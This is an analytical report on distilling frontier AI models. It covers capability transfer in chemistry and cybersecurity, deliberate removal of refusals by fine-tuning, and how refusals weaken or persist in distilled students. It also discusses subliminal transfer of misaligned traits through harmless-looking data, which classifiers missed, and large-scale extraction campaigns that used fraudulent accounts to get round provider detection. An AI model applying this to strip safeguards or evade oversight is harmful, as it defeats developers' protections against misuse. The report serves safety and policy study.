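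The study also covers only eight tasks in one field, and its models are now old. It is unclear whether newer models would raise or lower the result. Teachers have improved a great deal, and the study found that better teachers transfer more. But the leading open-weight models are now only months behind the closed ones, so the gap between student and teacher is smaller. A student could recover the same percentage of that gap and gain far less in absolute terms, yet end up much more capable than any student in the study.

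### Reasoning traces and summaries in cybersecurity

OpenAI has since run a related experiment in cybersecurity, published in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026). It started two students from the same model and trained both on the work of an Astra-class teacher (Astra is OpenAI's frontier model) in programming and defensive security. One student learned from the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that customers can see, and the other from the exact reasoning traces, which OpenAI hides. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning.

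日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports the scores below. They are for the student models with the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro also tests cybersecurity skill.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
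| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The exact traces were the better training data in all four comparisons. OpenAI concluded that large numbers of traces, even from permitted work, teach skills that apply well beyond that work, and that hiding traces limits how much capability passes to a student. As in the chemistry experiment, the teacher did only acceptable work, while ExploitBench tests a skill that attackers use.

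However, on both tests, the student trained on summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student trained on exact traces had scored before it. A light round of further training thus raised scores more than access to the hidden reasoning did. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between the two students on SEC-bench Pro, from 11.8 points to 7.8, but widened it on ExploitBench, from 6.4 to 9.8.

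The advantage of exact traces also depended on how long the students could reason. After reinforcement learning, and with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 13.6% for the student trained on exact traces. This may be because a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and runs out of tokens when the limit is low. OpenAI seems to consider the question open, since it plans to repeat the test with other students and training procedures.

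Academic work from two months earlier gives less support for hiding the traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that approximate reasoning could improve a student as much as the full hidden traces if reinforcement learning followed. OpenAI's students also had reinforcement learning, but the exact traces still helped more at the largest allowance. This discrepancy might come from differences in the amount of further training or in what the students were given in place of the traces.

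The scores in *日本時事新聞* don't include the teacher's score or the student's score before training, so they can't be used to calculate a PGR and compare it with the chemistry figures. They show how much the exact traces add over the summaries, but not how much the student learned from the summaries alone. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer its conclusion, since hiding reasoning protects its products from competitors as well as from misuse. That isn't a reason to dismiss the result, particularly since the published scores include the case where the summaries did better.

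### Imitation of ChatGPT in 2023

Both experiments appear to contradict a well-known earlier result. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Those models are long obsolete, but people still cite the paper as a reason not to worry about distillation.

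Crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, students trained on a broad mixture of conversations did no better than before that training, and on some tests they did worse. Adding more imitation data didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

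The students had learned how ChatGPT's answers look. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained one did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when asked the same question again, used a list 83% of the time. In one example, the student's explanation of a machine learning method was well organised, in much the same format as ChatGPT's, but completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise often missed such errors, and so did GPT-4 when the group used it as a judge. This is a good reason to be cautious about the chemistry results, which were also judged by a language model.

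The paper contains a less famous result as well. The group trained other students only on short factual questions and answers, and tested them on Natural Questions, a benchmark of that kind. Applying the PGR formula to their scores, with ChatGPT's 31 as the upper mark, gives:

| Student | Before | After broad data | PGR, broad data | After narrow data | PGR, narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
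| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | −50% | 22 | 36% |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | −45% | 27 | 64% |

The gains from narrow data are in the same range as those Kaunismaa and colleagues found in chemistry. Gudibande and colleagues said that copying a specific ability is far more feasible than copying a whole model, so the 2023 and 2026 papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Someone who wants an uncensored successor for one hazardous purpose needs only a narrow ability, and imitation already worked for narrow abilities in 2023.

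Several other differences probably contributed. Llama 3.3 70B is much larger than any of the 2023 students and began with far more knowledge, and Gudibande and colleagues had predicted that improving the base model would help more than adding imitation data. Their broad dataset consisted largely of everyday conversations, which contain little that would help on a test of facts. Students can learn more from detailed technical answers. They also noted that they had used simple methods to collect data and had trained the students only to copy ChatGPT's answers, without using ChatGPT to grade the students' own attempts. OpenAI's experiment added reinforcement learning, which rewards a student only for getting the result right.

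It is unclear whether students gain new knowledge from a teacher's answers or only get better at using what they learned in pre-training. Gudibande and colleagues thought of fine-tuning as a way to extract existing knowledge, and Kaunismaa and colleagues likewise describe their method as eliciting capabilities. If fine-tuning does only that, the student's pre-training limits how much any teacher can help, and developers of open-weight models could lower that limit by leaving hazardous material out of the pre-training data. If the teacher also passes on new knowledge, the limit rises with every new frontier model. The chemistry results don't settle this. Better teachers produced larger gains, which suggests new knowledge, but their answers might also be better at drawing out knowledge the student already had.

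The 2023 student models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution. As they trained on more of its conversations, their output became less toxic and they learned to decline requests in a similar way. This is consistent with imitation, since the conversations included examples of ChatGPT declining.

### Broad capability and the size of the student

A company that distils a frontier model to build a competing product wants much more than one narrow ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far this broader distillation can go. It lists the scores of DeepSeek's R1 and four smaller models trained on R1's written reasoning on AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

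| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(R1 has far more parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.) The largest student came close to R1 in mathematics but scored about nine points lower in science. The smallest did respectably on MATH but got less than half of R1's score on the other two tests. How well distillation seems to work therefore depends heavily on the test, and it looks easiest on MATH, where every model scores above 80%.

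Epoch AI tried to convert results like these into savings in computing power. It estimates that distilling R1 reduced the pre-training compute a student needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It expects distillation to reduce compute needs by several times across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow but not close a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Epoch calls the evidence patchy, and some of it is indirect. For example, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

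Imitation is also only one stage in building a strong general model. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that a frontier model's answers are most useful when a developer moves into a new domain, where they can provide a first training set. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning before the result competes with the leading open-weight models. This is a large obstacle for a company starting from scratch, but it matters less to someone who downloads a finished open-weight model and wants to improve it in one subject, as in the chemistry experiment.

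Epoch AI adds that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and less capable in general, and that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. Hazardous chemistry presumably requires a lot of recall, so a small student model could learn to reason much like its teacher and still get important details wrong. The grader in the chemistry experiment caught mistakes of this kind only about half the time.

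## Experiments on what happens to refusals during further training

The student models in the chemistry experiment answered every request before training, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to refusals. A company that distils a frontier model may start from an open-weight model that does refuse. After training on the teacher's answers, that student might keep its own refusals, lose them or take on the teacher's. The training objective has no term for safety, so it doesn't rule out any of these outcomes.

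### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants a model without refusals can remove them with further training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues with showing that fine-tuning can make a model comply with dangerous requests, and can weaken refusals even when the training data looks harmless.

The toolkit, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much danger a model's refusals are holding back. It multiplies two measurements:

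E = a × c.

Here a is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and c is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the value of E after someone removes the refusals minus its value before.

The group tested Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing refusals hardly changed it. Removing refusals did raise compliance, from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in every model, the gap in E would be 0.90 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50 for the smallest Llama and 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77 for the largest. The gap widens with size because larger models know more and only their refusals keep E low. E stayed below 0.05 for most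 of the intact Llama models, so a developer who tested only those would see almost no increase in danger as the models grew.

E is a crude measure. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed every answer and never refused would still score about 0.25. Choosing the right option is also much easier than writing a usable plan, and Dombrowski and colleagues concede that E may be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins. Llama 3.3 70B, the main student model in the chemistry experiment, was an exception to the general pattern because it complied far more often than related models even with its refusals intact.

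Removing refusals with one of the toolkit's two methods lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other method left quality about the same, so an attacker doesn't have to accept a worse model.

OpenAI ran a more demanding version of this test before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

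The released gpt-oss scored 0 on a biology test with long written answers because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute such gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater skill. The altered model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals had barely mattered.

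They compared the altered model with a non-refusing version of o3, then OpenAI's closed frontier model. The altered gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was also weaker than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for "High" capability in both fields. In biology, this means roughly that the model couldn't give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

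The altered gpt-oss was generally more capable than other open-weight models of mid-2025, but often only slightly. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on one test, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on another, and within the margin of error of all three comparison models on a third. It had a clear lead only on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, where the released version also led clearly. The group hadn't altered the other models, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead.

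OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the danger from models already available, and this contributed to its decision to go ahead. The conclusion seems reasonable for August 2025. But a developer who uses this standard compares each release with the last one, so a series of small increases in danger can all pass. All of the models OpenAI compared are now well behind the best open-weight models.

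A collector can remove a student model's refusals without giving up the model's capability. Whether refusals survive distillation on their own therefore matters more for developers who distil in good faith, and for the people who use their products, than for collectors.

### Distillation on harmless tasks

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller students from the same families. The students already had refusal training, and the distillation used only harmless instructions. A chat template formats a conversation before the model reads it, using special markers to show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. The group trained some students with these markers and others on the same text without them, then tested all of them with the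 markers, as a deployed chatbot would normally run.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that the students answered on two of the group's four tests, so a higher figure means weaker refusals.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, no chat markers | After, chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
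| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Distillation with chat markers weakened refusals in every row, by 4 to 35 points. The loss was smaller on the other two tests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, where no student answered more than 11% of requests afterwards. The size of the loss depends heavily on the test. Gemma was by far the worst affected on SORRY-Bench but the least affected on HarmBench.

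The group also fine-tuned the students on the dataset's own reference answers, with no teacher involved. With chat markers, that raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure to 53.2% and Qwen's HarmBench figure to 31.9%, slightly higher than distillation did. For Llama on HarmBench, distillation had the larger effect (39.8% against 22.5%). Much of the loss of refusals therefore seems to come from further training of any kind, and a study that reports such a loss after distillation needs this control to show that the teacher caused it.

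To find a mechanism, Budathoki and colleagues compared each model's "refusal direction" before and after distillation. They calculated this direction as the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. On their measure of similarity, 1 means that the direction did not change. The similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 without chat markers, but with them it was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. They suggest that models learn to refuse partly in response to the chat markers, and that thousands of harmless conversations with the same markers overwrite this association.

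The explanation is plausible but incomplete. When the group trained Llama without chat markers, the model's refusal direction hardly moved (0.97), and that direction separated harmful from harmless requests slightly better than before. Yet the model's HarmBench figure rose by almost 18 points, so something other than the refusal direction must have changed.

The group recommends training without chat markers and deploying with them. This helps on the standard tests, but some of the damage seems to show up when the models are tested without the markers. In those tests, students trained without markers answered 13 to 21 percentage points more of the SORRY-Bench requests than the original models did. A developer who followed the advice and ran only the standard tests could miss this.

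These students were very small, and they learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as from text. The experiment is therefore more like a company shrinking its own model than an outsider collecting answers from a frontier service.

### Training on a teacher's refusals

The obvious remedy is to include refusals in the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to pass on the refusal behavior of OpenAI's o1-mini this way. They collected its responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three open-weight student models on them. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The table shows the share of those prompts that produced an unsafe answer. For o1-mini, the share was 3.1%.

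| Student | Before training | After all responses | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all of the responses made Gemma 16.6 points less safe in this run and about 14.7 points less safe on average over several runs. Qwen got slightly but consistently worse. Llama's change of 1.4 points wasn't statistically significant, so the paper's statement that every student got worse is too strong. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

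Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that many of the teacher's responses weren't plain refusals. A grader model classed about a third of the responses as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject that stay just on the safe side. A student that imitates these may learn to engage with harmful prompts without learning where its teacher stops. The second is that students amplify their teacher's occasional failures. The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning.

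The last column of the table supports the explanation based on boundary cases. When the group removed those cases and kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, and Gemma's safety fell by less than half as much. The group considers forgetting the most important cause, but the results fit that explanation less well. All three students got worse at school mathematics, which suggests forgetting. However, Llama's mathematics score fell about as much when it trained on simple refusals (from 70.4% to 61.5%) as when it trained on everything (to 62.6%), yet its refusals improved only when it trained on simple refusals. The group didn't test the amplification idea separately.

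So student models can learn a teacher's refusals if the training data contains enough clear examples, which agrees with the 2023 imitation study by Gudibande and colleagues. Someone collecting data to train a model in chemistry or programming would normally leave refusals out.

### Hidden transfer between copies of one model

However, a student may pick up a teacher's traits even from filtered data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on those sequences, a second copy of the original model named owls as its favourite animal much more often. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning that it had harmful tendencies its developers didn't want. The researchers kept only its reasoning on mathematics problems that was correct and looked harmless, but the student trained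 on it still became misaligned. They couldn't find signs of the traits by reading the data, and language models used as classifiers couldn't reliably detect them either.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Training on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed another GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen2.5 model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained them from the same checkpoint.

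Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to explain this dependence. A simplified version goes as follows. Let θ be the parameters that both models start from, and θ + d the teacher's parameters once it has the trait, with d small. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output depends on each parameter. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. How far this change points in the direction of d depends on

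dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. If the models start from different parameters, the argument fails, because the same parameter does different work in each. The theorem covers one small step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will appear after thousands.

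Applied to refusals, this gives little reason to expect a frontier model's caution to pass unnoticed into another company's open-weight model. It is a bigger concern when someone removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uses the result to train a clean copy. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured that case with Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They weakened each teacher's refusals to several degrees, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. A control student learned from the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is

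τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate),

where each rate is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model answered unsafely. At 0 the student absorbed none of the teacher's loss, and at 1 it absorbed all of it.

| Model | Weakened teacher | Student | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Llama 2 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
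| Llama 2 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Llama's students kept nearly all of their refusals until the teacher had lost almost all of its own, while Qwen's students lost refusals steadily from much earlier. In the last row, the control student answered 6% of the requests and the original teacher 4%, so the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) ≈ 0.61. A student could go from refusing almost everything to answering most harmful requests after training on data that contained no harmful requests.

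With only 100 test requests, the smaller differences aren't reliable. König and colleagues also didn't try disturbing the teacher in some unrelated way, which would have shown whether the loss came from its missing refusals or from generally damaged text. Damaged text is a real concern for Llama, since 19% of the most weakened teacher's outputs were garbled, compared with none of Qwen's.

The control students also trained on harmless answers, but their rates were only one or two points above the original teachers', which seems to conflict with the losses Budathoki and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from the tests, because König and colleagues used JailbreakBench requests, on which Budathoki and colleagues' students had lost only 1.5 to about 8 points with chat markers. The control students were also learning from their own model's answers, so training had less to change.

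### Transfer between unrelated models

Later work shows that some traits do pass between models with different bases. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3 32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one more inclined to avoid it. These versions and the unaltered model answered the same science and technical questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained three smaller student models on each set of answers. One of the students, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, has no connection to Qwen.

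The students were tested on ManagerBench, where a model acting as a manager chooses between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. Granite avoided the harm in 28% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, 45% after the unaltered one and 52% after the harm-avoiding one. The figures for the student Qwen2.5 7B were 31%, 46% and 59%. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and Granite's results differed little between those teachers.

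This conflicts with the finding that hidden transfer needs a shared base, at least if "hidden" means only that the data looks harmless. However, one experiment used number sequences, which have no meaning that an unrelated model could interpret, and the other used written solutions, which might reveal something about how their author weighs options. Tang and Yen found that the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen a different next token at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words. Leaving those positions out of training reduced the difference between the two students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't eliminate the difference.

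The students did not differ consistently by teacher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure whether a model answers harmful requests. The teachers themselves differed very little on these tests (5.5% against 5.0% on HarmBench), because the researchers had set out to change one disposition and leave refusals alone. These results therefore don't show whether refusals pass between unrelated models.

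CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, tested a teacher that does refuse on certain subjects. In July 2026 it reported on students it had made by training OpenAI's gpt-oss on financial problems, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. Its chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, described the results in *Show HN*, which he posted as cgorlla on the forum Hacker News. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a politically sensitive Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese questions differed by 45 points. Every student stayed within one point of the gpt-oss model it started from.

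Readers objected that this was bound to happen, since the training data didn't cover those subjects. Gorlla replied that this was the purpose of the test, and that companies usually distil for one narrow task. Tang and Yen's student models picked up a disposition from unrelated data, so the objection can't be the full explanation. The amount of data may matter more. CTGT's training sets had fewer than 200 examples each, according to a passage of its write-up that one reader quoted, while Tang and Yen started with more than 16,000 questions.

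The choice of teacher model may also matter. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training the open-weight OLMo 3 32B on other models' responses and then asking it who it worked for. On one such question, it named OpenAI in seven of eight answers after training on GPT-4o's responses, and Anthropic in seven of eight after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. Responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

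Semafor, a news site, reported that CTGT had studied only one pairing of models and hadn't tested general safety refusals. CTGT sells distilled models to financial firms, which have been wary of anything derived from Chinese AI. The student model, gpt-oss, never had DeepSeek's censorship, so training didn't strip it away. The experiment therefore doesn't support the Semafor writer's inference that if censorship is easy to remove, other guardrails are too. The student kept its own behaviour on subjects that the new data didn't cover, which is, if anything, mildly reassuring about its other refusals.

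### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum claims that a distilled student learns little, if any, of its source's safety training. This is probably right in the usual case, where a collector keeps only useful answers. But distillation can also make a student safer, as it did for two of Zhang and colleagues' three students when they were trained on clear refusals. None of these studies tested whether a student with no refusals becomes more cautious when it is trained only on the harmless answers of an unrelated frontier model with strong refusals.

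Distillation can also weaken refusals that a student model already had, but the size of the loss varies widely. In Budathoki and colleagues' study, it ranged from nothing to 35 points, depending on the student, the test and the format of the data. Ordinary fine-tuning did similar damage in several cases, so a company that trained its model on answers written by its own staff could have much the same problem. Even after these losses, most of the students still refused most harmful requests. To get a model that refuses almost nothing, someone generally has to remove the refusals on purpose or start with a model that lacks them.

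A developer can also restore refusals, though the method matters. After distillation, Tang and Yen fine-tuned some of their students on safe responses, but HarmBench compliance rose from 21% to 60% for one Qwen2.5 student and from 9% to about 65% for one Granite student. Zhang and colleagues had found the same kind of failure, but a much smaller one. Training that compared pairs of replies and favoured the safer one worked far better, reducing compliance to 7% and 0.5% with almost no loss on the science questions. It also made the students more likely to avoid harm on ManagerBench, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of the unaltered teacher. A developer can therefore largely ensure that a distilled model refuses in its own service, but not in copies of a model whose parameters it publishes.

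## What providers and governments report about large-scale collection

In the experiments, researchers chose the questions, the teacher and the student. Since February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US government have reported real collection on a far larger scale, most of it by Chinese companies that build commercial models. The reports give the number of exchanges (an exchange is one prompt and its answer) and name most of the companies accused, but they give much less evidence of what the student models gained.

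### Anthropic's counts in February and September 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of use.

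DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax mostly sought commercially valuable skills. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. Moonshot collected data on both, as well as on data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek collected reasoning on varied tasks and had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Such training would make the models more restrictive, though not about anything Anthropic considers dangerous.

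Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions. It relied on IP addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and in some cases information from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the request details to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched them to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fit the company's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This kind of evidence is appropriate for attribution, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't publish the records.

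The figures in Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), were much larger than those from February. The table compares the two sets.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
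| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Collection probably did grow, but better detection could account for some of the difference. For example, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates that campaign from 22 April to 5 June, and CyberScoop, a security news site, puts it at 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, or 640,000 exchanges a day. The later count works out at about 1.6 million a day. Either Alibaba sped up in June and July, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. The two periods overlap, so the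 two figures should not be added together.

It is also unclear how many of these exchanges ended up in a training set. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' output. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic's totals don't separate relayed requests from prompts written to collect data, so some of the 190 million exchanges may have been used only to answer customers and not for training.

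The counts are also too low because a developer can count only what it detects on its own service. As CNAS points out, many customers reach frontier models through cloud companies, and Amazon's cloud business promises not to share customers' prompts and the models' answers with the models' developers. Anthropic also reports that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. Such a buyer might never appear in the developer's logs.

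### Reports from Google, OpenAI and the US government

Google reported over 100,000 prompts in a single campaign that aimed to extract a model's reasoning. CNAS notes that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't explicitly identify the actors.

In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reports. On 30 September, OpenAI described a more recent campaign, whose operators wanted the reasoning that it hides from customers. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

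OpenAI blamed individuals working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity and said it didn't know whether the rest was related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. The claim is plausible, since Anthropic independently accused Moonshot of seeking hidden reasoning in the same months, but readers can't verify it. OpenAI also partly inferred the activity's purpose, since it could observe the prompts but not any later training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation".

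The US government joined the accusations in April, when a White House memo described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the US agencies for electronic intelligence, civilian cybersecurity and federal policing, published a more detailed joint advisory. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

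Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the models on the list. DeepSeek released updated versions later that year, and the agencies may have meant those. For Moonshot they list gpt-oss-20b, which is open-weight, so not every item required unauthorised access. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which matches what the providers report. But the agencies may have relied on the providers' records, in which case the agreement adds little evidence.

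Chinese officials reject all of these accusations. The embassy in Washington called the April claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the agencies' accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The ministry is right about the technique, but the accusation concerns false identities and stolen credentials, which distillation doesn't require. Moonshot didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment on an earlier accusation before the article was published.

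### What the volume gives away

Dividing exchanges by accounts shows how little some of these accounts did.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 |
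| Moonshot, relayed requests over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| OpenAI's July campaign, two busiest days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

These averages are based on rounded figures and hide a lot of detail. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February report came from "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. Some accounts also carried unrelated customers' traffic. Still, a programmer who works with an AI model all day could produce several hundred exchanges in a few weeks, and many casual users send more than four prompts in two days. A provider checking accounts one at a time would have had little reason to flag the users in OpenAI's case for their volume.

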